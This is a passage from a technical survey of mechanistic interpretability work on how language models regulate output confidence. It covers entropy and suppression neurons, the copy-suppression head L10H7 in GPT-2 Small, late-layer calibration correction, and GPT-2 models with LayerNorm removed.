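| 4 | 1.25, 0.63, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.24 | 1.04 |
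| 10 | 1.1, 0.25, −0.4 | 0.61, 0.26, 0.14 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |

The rare token is more likely at first, and the common one overtakes it when the scale has grown by a factor of 2.5. The entropy rises and then falls, because the constant part alone gives a distribution that isn't uniform. Changes this large are only for illustration. If the scale grows by 10%, the constant part gets a weight of about 9%, so an entropy neuron in GPT-2 would still look much like a plain temperature change with a slight pull toward common tokens.

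This pull could help explain why entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small affect the divergence from $P_{\text{freq}}$ so much, since that model has the strongest offset in its family. But ordinary flattening would also reduce the divergence. Repeating the ablation while dividing the constant part by the same factor as everything else could show how much of the effect comes from the pull.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in classifiers and other predictors given inputs unlike their training data. The signal from such inputs tended to shrink as it passed through the network, so the constant terms largely determined the output, which drifted toward the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each label. They didn't test next-token prediction. Uniformly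 shrinking a language model's residual stream would not have this effect, because the final normalization would undo the shrinking.

### Models without an offset

In Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, $c$ is zero, so a larger scale acts only as a higher temperature and moves predictions toward the uniform distribution. It also divides $\lambda$ by the same factor as the rest of the vector, which weakens any positive pull toward token frequencies. These models therefore need components that write along the frequency direction before the final normalization in order to fall back on token frequencies. The behaviour of $\lambda$ in Llama suggests that Llama has such components.

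Part of that contribution hardly varies with the text. Macocco and colleagues examined outlier dimensions, the few entries of the last layer's output vector that take extreme values on most inputs. Llama-3-8B has 12 of them among 4,096. Setting them to zero lowered the model's next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% and raised the number of different tokens it ranked first from 8,034 to 12,030. With only those 12 left, it ranked 150 different tokens first, mostly ones like "in", "and" and the comma.

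Five of the eight models showed this pattern, and four of those five use RMSNorm. The outlier dimensions favour common tokens even when the model correctly predicts something else, so the other dimensions have to outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term. In an RMSNorm model, however, the scale divides them along with everything else, so they are not constant in the sense used in the derivation. Macocco and colleagues leave to future work whether token frequency neurons produce part of this signal.

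### Rare-token neurons

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, mean-ablated last-layer neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models and ranked them by the average absolute change in loss on rare tokens. They defined rare tokens as those below the 15th percentile of frequency, excluding an extremely rare group that behaved erratically. About 1% of neurons had far more influence than the trend among the rest would predict. They found no such group when they ranked neurons the same way on common tokens.

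These rare-token neurons tend to be active together, but they don't seem to depend on dedicated attention heads. Disabling a single influential head in the last two layers changed their activations no more than disabling a random one. Disabling all the heads in a layer changed them by almost half.

Liu, Wang and Li selected these neurons by their effect on the loss and didn't test whether that effect runs through the frequency direction. The neurons may overlap with token frequency neurons, but nobody has shown that they are the same. An entropy neuron could also meet the selection criterion, because reducing a model's confidence matters most for tokens to which it assigns low probability, and those are often rare.

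An earlier study by the same researchers, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), gives a small reason for doubt. It separated neurons that boost rare tokens from those that suppress them. If the two groups had opposite effects along a single frequency direction, their weight vectors should tend to point in opposite directions. But in five GPT-2 and Pythia models, the average cosine between the groups was slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.15. Both teams studied Pythia 410M and GPT-2 Small, so comparing their lists of neurons would settle most of the question.

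## Other upper-layer components that change confidence

Entropy neurons barely change how tokens are ranked, while components that act on token frequency can reorder them. Other upper-layer components also change confidence, mostly by acting on particular tokens. These include neurons that suppress groups of tokens and attention heads that suppress copying. Researchers have also described a late drop in overconfidence, but they have yet to trace it to individual components.

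### Suppression neurons

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the output vectors of neurons in GPT-2 Medium by the unembedding matrix, which shows how much an active neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. Many late neurons had easily recognizable patterns. One raised the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years in ordinary text, and left nearly all other tokens alone. Another lowered the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A third raised the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowered the rest. The researchers call these prediction, suppression and partition neurons, respectively.

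They detected the patterns automatically with two statistics. If $e_t$ is a neuron's effect on token $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects over the vocabulary, then

$$\text{skew} = \mathrm{mean}_t\left(\frac{e_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathrm{mean}_t\left(\frac{e_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows which side they are on. An idealized neuron that adds 1 to the logits of 100 tokens out of 50,000 and nothing to the others has a kurtosis of about 498, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, and a skew of about +22. If it subtracts 1 instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is about −22. An idealized partition neuron, which splits the vocabulary into equal halves, has a kurtosis of 1 and a skew of 0, but partition neurons can be identified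 by their high variance instead.

In five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the middle layer, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia has separate input and output embedding matrices, so sharing one matrix can't fully explain the pattern.

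In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) counted prediction and suppression neurons in 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. Prediction neurons were densest at around 85% of the models' depth, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts both types in models that run the same block of layers several times. They tend to be in the final layers, which run only once, although Ouro also has them in its repeated block.

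A suppression neuron can change the ranking of tokens, and its effect on confidence depends on which tokens have the highest logits. The next table shows several changes to the three logits from earlier sections (6, 4 and 2).

| Change | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Temperature of 1.58 | 0.73, 0.21, 0.06 | 0.72 |
| First logit lowered by 0.88 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 | 0.68 |
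| First logit lowered by 2.5 | 0.35, 0.57, 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Second logit lowered by 1 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.27 |

Lowering the first logit by 0.88 reduces the top token's probability as much as raising the temperature to 1.58. But lowering the logit keeps the second token 7.4 times as likely as the third, while the higher temperature cuts that ratio to 3.5. If the first logit falls by more than 2, the second token becomes the most likely. Lowering the second logit instead makes the prediction sharper.

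### The ensemble hypothesis

Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years is often active just before a year, even though lowering the logits of years there raises the loss. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. The model also has prediction neurons for years, and the final logits depend on the summed outputs of both kinds of neuron. If each neuron makes a partly independent error, the errors partly cancel. For example, the average of 16 independent estimates, each typically off by 0.4, is typically off by 0.1. The group could then give a better calibrated estimate than any one neuron.

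Lad and colleagues tested part of this idea on words ending in "-ing". They trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing", using 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons. Every classifier that used several of the best neurons beat every classifier that used only one. Classifiers using some groups of prediction neurons also beat the model's own average accuracy, though they had the advantage of being trained only for this task.

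This is decent evidence that information about a single outcome is spread over many neurons, but much weaker evidence about calibration, because the model may weight the same activations differently. A more direct test would be to take all positions where the model gives years a total probability of about 0.7, check how often a year follows, and repeat the count with the suppression neurons ablated.

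It's also unclear whether the late shift to suppression usually sharpens predictions or flattens them. Lad and colleagues call the last stage of processing "residual sharpening" because suppression neurons may remove leftover features and unlikely tokens. But in some models, including Pythia, entropy under the logit lens rises in the final layers, which they interpret as a sign that the model is moderating overconfident predictions. The table shows that suppression can either sharpen or flatten predictions. The entropy curves alone aren't enough to establish that suppression neurons cause the rise, because other components in those layers also change the output.

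Other work on the last layers has similar gaps. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that the final layer suppresses the correct answer to factual questions in various models. For GPT-2 models, it suggests that the last MLP pushes the residual stream toward an average prediction, which limits the loss when the model is wrong. This would be another fallback, similar to falling back on token frequencies. In models with gated activations, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes late "depletion" neurons, which roughly subtract the direction they detect. These neurons may remove features near the end of the network, but the study left ablation experiments to future work.

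### An attention head that suppresses copying

The best-understood component of this kind is L10H7, attention head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that consistently made the correct answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained why such heads can be useful. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", copied from the context. L10H7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

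An attention head does two separable things. It chooses earlier positions by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, and it writes something that depends on the positions it chose. McDougall and colleagues first tested both in the weights, without any text:

- For the choice of position, they used a token's row of the unembedding matrix as the query, as if the model were predicting exactly that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same token in the context.
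- For the output, they calculated how the head changes every logit when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

The pattern also appeared in real text. When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

The next experiment measured how much of the head's behaviour this account explains. The researchers removed everything from the head's output except its negative push on the tokens it attended to, and kept only the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then measured the KL divergence from the model's original output and compared it with the divergence under mean ablation of the head. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the full head's effect. Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it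 writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained behaviour is in what the head writes.

McDougall and colleagues also measured how each head affects confidence by subtracting its direct contribution from the output. Most heads lower the entropy, whereas L10H7 raises it. They scored overconfidence by comparing the model's calibration curve, which plots accuracy against confidence, with that of a model that is always certain. The score is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for total overconfidence. Most heads raised the score, and L10H7 lowered it more noticeably than any other head.

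The study's text also states that removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident on balance. This conflicts with the head-by-head results, in which L10H7 reduces overconfidence, so removing its effect should make the model more overconfident. The sentence probably has the two states reversed. If so, the head's effect is about as large as GPT-2 Small's entire net miscalibration by this measure, which is a lot for one of 144 heads.

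Copy suppression can change the ranking of tokens, because it lowers the logit of a leading candidate but not those of its rivals. In practice the effect may be too weak to change the top token. In one well-studied task, the model has to finish sentences like "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary handed some milk to", where the answer is "John". L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 lower the logit of the correct name, but it still ranks first. In such cases the heads affect confidence much as an entropy neuron does, except that they preserve the order of the tokens only if the lead was large enough.

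L10H7's output depends on what earlier layers predict. In the task with the names, three other attention heads copy "John" to the output. When McDougall and colleagues ablated those heads, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Ablation can therefore misrepresent how much an earlier component contributes to confidence. The same applies to L10H7, because the head in layer 11 partly compensates when L10H7 is ablated.

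GPT-2 Small has at least two ways to limit its confidence in copying. The entropy neurons that respond to repeated text flatten the whole distribution, while L10H7 lowers the copied token's logit. McDougall and colleagues also found heads in GPT-2 Medium that match predicted tokens in the same way, and weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. They do not settle whether these heads formed because they reduce overconfidence or because they correct naive copying, with better calibration as a by-product.

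### A correction after the answer has settled

A model's confidence can keep changing after its answer has stopped changing. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) studied this in *Calibration Across Layers*, mainly using Phi-2, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They tested it on MMLU, which has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They applied the logit lens after every layer at the position where the model should give its answer letter, and calculated accuracy, ECE and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

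Accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22, then rose and levelled off at layer 25 or 26. Both calibration errors kept growing until about layer 28 and then shrank through layer 31. So for a few layers the model was near its peak accuracy but overconfident, and the last three layers removed much of that overconfidence. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase. They saw similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The phase was clearest on questions that test knowledge. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose more gradually, so it was harder to separate improvements in calibration from improvements in accuracy.

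They then looked for a direction in the residual stream that could account for the correction. With $A_i$ as the residual stream after layer $i$, they averaged the directions of the last three layers' updates:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1}\rVert}$$

Adding a small positive multiple of $\hat{c}$ to the residual stream lowered both calibration errors in Phi-2 without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from MMLU's humanities questions also worked on the benchmark's other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The result did not generalize to Mistral or LLaMA-2.

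Accuracy can stay the same even when the ranking changes. If a shift corrects 30 wrong answers but makes 30 right answers wrong, accuracy is unchanged although 60 answers are different. Adding a fixed vector adds a fixed pattern to the logits, apart from rescaling, and that pattern can reverse close decisions. Measuring the share of questions on which the top answer changed would show whether this happened.

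The direction seems to differ from the one that entropy neurons use. It is spread across the singular directions of the unembedding matrix, not concentrated in the effective null space. But a vector can change the normalization scale without lying in the null space. If the added vector is perpendicular to the residual stream and half as long, it lengthens the stream by about 12%, which shrinks the existing logits by about 11%. Repeating the experiment with the scale frozen would show how much of the improvement is an ordinary temperature effect. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether this direction is special.

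Joshi and colleagues also tested the null space by deleting the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding matrix's singular values. Accuracy stayed largely the same, and calibration errors fluctuated without a clear trend. They conclude that the null space has a limited, supporting role in calibration. But this experiment can't rule out a large role for entropy neurons, because the deletion doesn't change the residual stream, and whatever the neurons write into the null space still affects the normalization scale. The deletion removes only the deleted directions' direct effect on the logits, which is the smaller part of entropy neurons' effect in Phi-2.

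### Reading confidence before the last layer

The correction phase depends on a reading that the model itself never makes. Training fits the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the last layer's output, and nothing requires them to give sensible probabilities at layer 28. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey, write an intermediate reading of the residual stream $h$ as

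$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\rho h)\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is a map that the researcher chooses. The plain logit lens leaves $h$ unchanged, and other lenses use a different $\rho$. Each choice can give a different confidence for the same internal state, so "the model's confidence at layer 28" isn't a single quantity.

Normalization could make the lens misleading. As shown earlier, the gaps between logits depend on how much of the residual stream lies in directions that the unembedding matrix reads. In the middle of a network, the stream also carries information for later layers. If that information disappears between two layers, the lens gives a sharper prediction even though the evidence for each token is the same. Fitting a separate temperature at every layer would remove this effect on average. If that also removed the rise and fall in ECE, the correction phase would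 mostly reflect a change of scale.

The logit lens reading after layer 28 is exactly what Phi-2 would output if layers 29 to 31 added nothing. In that causal sense, the last three layers improve calibration on these questions. But removing the layers also removes their average contribution, which the output step may depend on. Replacing their output with its average would be a fairer comparison.

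The tuned lens does not solve the problem. Researchers train it to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that its predictions may therefore resemble the final output and hide intermediate steps. Because the final output isn't overconfident, a tuned lens could learn to undo overconfidence at layer 28, which would hide the correction phase.

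*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in GPT-2 Small and finds that their accuracy converges in the late layers. After layer 5, the top prediction is correct 8.6% of the time with the logit lens and 16.2% with the tuned lens. After layer 10, the figures are 34.4% and 37.3%. This makes readings from the last few layers more credible, though similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar confidence. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers, frequent tokens dominate the top predictions with the tuned lens but not with the logit lens.

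The gap is wider in newer models. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. By tracking which directions each lens relied on, they divided the layers into three phases. The first took up about 20% of a model's depth, the second 59% and the third 21%. They also measured how often each lens ranked the model's final choice first:

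| Phase | Trained lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 30% at the first layer | about 1% |
| Second | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Third | keeps rising | 30–50% |

The logit lens misses much of the developing prediction until the last phase. Accuracy in Phi-2 may jump when it does partly because the output matrix can then decode an answer that formed earlier.

If Phi-2 divides up in the same way, that last phase would cover about seven of its 32 layers (21%) and include the correction. Updates to the residual stream in this phase are up to ten times as long as before. In seven of the eight models they concentrate on fewer directions, and the MLPs contribute more than attention. Updates this large can change the normalization scale as well as the content of the prediction. Lombardo and colleagues interpret the phase as the model settling on a single candidate. This is compatible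 with reducing confidence, because they measured which token ranked first or in the top five, not its probability, and a model could settle on a token while lowering that token's probability. Their evidence is also correlational.

### Languages other than English

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, found that the final output is mostly the best place to read a model's confidence in English, but not in most other languages. They tested eight model families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on human-translated multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. On MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. Calibration was best at the last layer in English, but in many other languages it was best somewhere from layer 24 of 32 onward and then got worse.

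Zhou and colleagues' English result seems to conflict with the correction phase, because ECE fell steadily with depth instead of rising and then falling. Part of the difference arises because Joshi and colleagues scored each layer's own prediction, while Zhou and colleagues measured how much probability each earlier layer gave the model's final answer. An early layer gives that answer almost no probability, and LLaMA3's final answers in English are right 61% of the time, so its ECE starts near 61% and can fall a lot in later layers. That explains the lower layers, but a burst of overconfidence near the end should still be visible under either definition. The formula in the multilingual study also omits the final normalization. If the code does too, growth in the norm of the residual stream would act like a falling temperature, and the two sets of curves wouldn't be comparable.

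Using intermediate layers considerably improved calibration on separate test questions. For each language, the LACE method averages the predictions of the layers that are better calibrated than the last one. It had the lowest ECE without further calibration.

| Source of LLaMA3's confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4% | 0.64 |
| Final layer with one fitted temperature | 23.4% | 0.64 |
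| Best single layer | 14.3% | 0.71 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.73 |

A lower ECE doesn't by itself prove that earlier layers hold better information. If a model is overconfident in a language, any layer with flatter predictions will look better calibrated. For example, LLaMA3 was right only 18% of the time on Bengali mathematics problems, and the ECE of one confidence measure was 69% at the last layer and 9% at layer 30. LACE also takes the input's language into account, unlike the single temperature.

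The last column, AUROC, is more informative. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Rescaling the confidence hardly affects AUROC, and the fitted temperature left it at 0.64. The rise to 0.71 therefore suggests that an intermediate layer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than the final output does. In LLaMA-3.1-70B, LACE raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79. In Aya, a multilingual model, however, the best single layer had a slightly lower AUROC than the last layer.

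Zhou and colleagues suggest that the final layers specialize in English output at the expense of confidence in other languages. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it by changing a model's training. Their results do show that late changes in confidence involve more than a temperature adjustment, because they discard information about which answers are right, which a temperature can't do. Liang and colleagues make a similar point with a small Qwen2.5 model, whose repeated answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result while its hidden state still showed signs of uncertainty.

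### Rewritten news

Even in English, the late correction can fail when the text changes. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three instruction-tuned models whether news articles were real or fake. The models were LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the articles came from three datasets. On the original articles, all nine combinations of model and dataset showed the correction phase under the logit lens: confidence overshot accuracy once the answer emerged, and then the final layers brought it down. (In the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter, so only the upper layers are informative.)

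The correction was far from complete on harder material. LLaMA-3-8B had an accuracy of 87% and an ECE of 0.016 on a dataset called LUN, but an accuracy of 60% and an ECE of 0.173 on GossipCop. If the calibration error on GossipCop is all overconfidence, the model's average confidence there was about 77%. That is roughly 10 percentage points lower than on LUN, while accuracy was 27 points lower.

The researchers then used articles that another language model had rewritten, putting fake stories in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones in the style of tabloids. Final accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, while ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On LUN, confidence stayed near 0.95 in the upper layers although accuracy was at or below the 50% expected from guessing. Sensational or emotional rewrites raised ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while neutral or objective ones changed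 it by −0.03 to +0.10.

These results suggest that the final layers lack a general ability to detect errors. They may reduce confidence by an amount that suits familiar text, or they may rely on cues that the rewriting removes. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) gives some reason to expect that they respond only weakly to errors. In five models, wrong answers tended to settle at later layers than right ones, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

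The news experiment can't show whether the models fail only when judging truth. One language model produced all the style rewrites, and its sensational prose may be strange enough to impair performance on any task. Singh and colleagues propose asking the same models to classify the same rewritten articles by topic. If the models stayed accurate and well calibrated on that task, the problem would lie in how they judge whether news is true.

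## What happens to confidence when normalization is removed

If entropy neurons work through the normalization scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale never changes. The experiments that froze the scale tested this one neuron at a time, in models that had never run without normalization. The strongest direct test of the mechanism so far is in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, where Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed normalization from all four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model as they did so, which means it could have learned another way to regulate its confidence.

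### Dividing by a constant

The researchers replaced the standard deviation in LayerNorm, which differs from token to token, with a fixed number $\bar{\sigma}$, its average over many tokens:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\bar{\sigma}}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Without the final normalization, adding a vector in the exact null space of the unembedding matrix to the residual stream doesn't change the logits, so entropy neurons can no longer affect the output this way. In principle, the model could control its temperature more simply by scaling the rest of the stream, because doubling it doubles the part of the logits that depends on the text.

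Replacing every normalization layer at once ruins the model, so the researchers replaced them in stages while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. In GPT-2 Medium, they started with the normalization layers before the 24 MLPs, replacing one every two steps from step 20. They then replaced the normalization before attention, first for the queries and keys and then for the values. They replaced the final normalization last, at step 188 of 500.

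Heimersheim (2024) developed the procedure on GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. According to the paper's blog version, each replacement raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, or sometimes 5, and the loss typically came back down within 10 to 100 steps. Changing too much at once raised the loss to about 8, and the model usually did not recover. One reader asked in the comments whether a model without working entropy neurons would still regulate its confidence.

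To make the method work on larger models, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues added an auxiliary loss:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{mean}_t\,(\sigma_t - \hat{\sigma})^2$$

$\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the final residual stream at token $t$, $\hat{\sigma}$ is its average over the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average leaves out the first token and end-of-text markers, where the stream's norm is unusually large. The penalty keeps the norm similar across tokens, so a constant can better replace $\sigma_t$ as the divisor. It also makes the model less likely to use the norm as a temperature.

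### The control and the cost

Fine-tuning changes a model even if its normalization stays in place. The researchers therefore trained a control version of each model for the same number of steps, with normalization and without the auxiliary loss. These are the losses on held-out OpenWebText:

| Model | Original | Control | Without normalization | Cost relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
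| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves every model even when normalization is removed, but the control, which keeps normalization, improves more. Without the control, the improvement would seem to come from removing normalization. Removal raises the loss slightly, by about 0.03 nats in GPT-2 XL, and longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate the difference.

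*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller increase in loss, 0.009 nats, from replacing all 25 normalization layers in another model of about GPT-2's size. These are all small models by current standards. The original paper concluded that normalization can't play a substantial role in language modeling, while the 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it.

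### Confidence in GPT-2 Medium

Although the loss barely changed, confidence changed considerably. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's output was 2.86 nats in the original and 2.53 in the normalization-free version, while the ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first ECE as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 were the strongest entropy neurons in the last layer of the original, the control and the normalization-free model. Mean-ablating any of them raised the loss in the original, with the largest effect for 3144. The effects were smaller in the control and disappeared in the normalization-free model. Ablating all three together lowered the entropy by over 3% in the original but had no measurable effect in the normalization-free model.

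Some of this follows from arithmetic, as it did when researchers froze the scale. The new finding is that 312 further steps of fine-tuning didn't give these neurons a direct effect on the logits. They kept their long output vectors, but that doesn't mean they had gained another use, because at this run's learning rate and weight decay, an unused vector would have shrunk by less than 0.2% in that time.

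### How much the neurons explain

The loss of these neurons probably contributes to the overconfidence, but it doesn't seem to be the whole cause. A 3% drop from 2.86 nats is about 0.09 nats, so the three neurons would account for only about a quarter of the total drop of 0.33. Other entropy neurons could account for some of the rest, and so could fine-tuning itself. The paper doesn't give the control's entropy for GPT-2 Medium, so the effect of fine-tuning on that model is unknown.

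For GPT-2 XL, it gives figures for all three versions. If a model's probabilities match how often each token actually occurs, its average loss equals its average entropy. The loss minus the entropy is therefore a rough measure of overconfidence, which I've added to the published results as the third row:

| GPT-2 XL on filtered Pile text | Original | Control | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
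| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| ECE | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The control is more confident than the normalization-free model. By the measure in the third row, fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the increase in overconfidence, but the ECE rises only when normalization is removed. The entropy neurons matter less in the larger models. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have a less well-defined null space.

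Researchers separated average confidence from calibration in GPT-2 Small by ablating the top three entropy neurons in the control model. This brought the control's entropy to about 2.785 nats, the same as in the normalization-free model. The losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly the whole original gap between the two models on filtered text from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. Ablating the neurons thus reproduced the difference in average confidence but almost none of the difference in loss. The normalization-free model may be confident at the wrong tokens, or it may predict slightly worse without becoming less confident.

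The neurons weakened in the control, which further complicates the comparison. Fine-tuning slightly shrank the effective null space in the smaller models, which might be part of the reason, but Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues write that they have no good explanation. Because of this weakening, the neurons' effect in the original model overstates how much influence they had left to lose after fine-tuning.

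Removing normalization also changed the model far from its output. In the versions of GPT-2 Medium with normalization, the length of the residual stream at the first token grew from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without normalization, it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that use the first token as a sink fell from 55% to 45%. Such changes could also affect calibration. The researchers suggest that attention and MLP layers may handle uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more. In slides for the 2026 conference, Baroni and colleagues still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

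### Logits that grow during training

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, describe another possible cause. A final normalization cancels the overall length of the residual stream, so training has no reason to increase it. Without one, a longer stream gives larger logits. If the stream $x$ grows in proportion to its current length, the loss $L$ changes at the rate

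$$x\cdot\nabla L = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct token. With logits of 6, 4 and 2, this is −0.30 if the first token is correct, so a stream 1% longer lowers the loss by about 0.003. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth "logit chasing".

When the leading token is wrong, growth raises the loss instead. If the second token is correct, for example, the rate is +1.70. If each token is correct as often as the model predicts, the rates average to zero. Logit chasing therefore can't by itself explain overconfidence on new text of the kind the model trained on. It could explain overconfidence if the model has partly memorized its training text, or if the test text is harder to predict than the training text.

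Kanavalau and colleagues found that logits grew rapidly without a final normalization in models of up to 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. A penalty that kept the residual stream's scale near a fixed target strongly suppressed this growth. The auxiliary loss in the earlier GPT-2 study instead pulls each token's scale toward the current average, so it doesn't stop the average from rising.

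They also fine-tuned two versions of each GPT-2 model with the fixed-target penalty, one with no normalization and one with only the final normalization layer. On filtered Pile text, removing that final layer as well changed the loss by +0.004, +0.026, −0.010 and +0.016 nats, from the smallest model to the largest. So once a model has adapted, the final normalization, including its role in the entropy neurons' mechanism, seems to lower the loss by at most a few hundredths of a nat.

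Comparing calibration in the versions with and without a final normalization would be a good test of the entropy neurons' role, because these neurons can still work in the version that has one. If both versions were equally overconfident, the loss of the neurons' effect couldn't be the main cause.

Normalization also limits how extreme the logits can get, because it fixes the length of the vector that the unembedding matrix receives. Without that limit, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 on unfiltered Pile text, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. The high average came from three passages out of 10,000, which contained characters or combinations of characters missing from OpenWebText, such as tabs. The loss on some later tokens in these passages exceeded a million. Removing normalization doesn't always cause this failure, since the version by Kanavalau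 and colleagues without any normalization had an average loss of 2.65 on the Pile.

### What direct logit attribution misses

Researchers often estimate a component's contribution to a prediction with direct logit attribution. They take the vector $c$ that the component added to the residual stream $r$, apply the final normalization with the scale from the original run, and multiply by the unembedding matrix. The actual direct effect comes from subtracting $c$ and letting the scale change:

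$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r-c)$$

An entropy neuron's direct effects can be completely different from its direct logit attribution. In the earlier example, a neuron that adds 3 along a null direction changes the logits from 6, 4 and 2 to 3.79, 2.53 and 1.26, so its direct effects are −2.21, −1.47 and −0.74. Direct logit attribution gives zero for all three because it holds the normalization scale fixed, and this neuron changes the logits only through that scale.

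The error is large for other components too. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct token. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect in the original model, 58% in the control and zero in the model without normalization. These percentages may overstate the error in the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit would count as an error but wouldn't change the softmax output.

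Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain how an ordinary attention head can change the scale. A head that supports the correct token often writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shortens the residual stream, and the normalization then amplifies everything that remains. If the scale falls from $S$ to $S'$, the correct token's logit $z$ changes by

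$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$$

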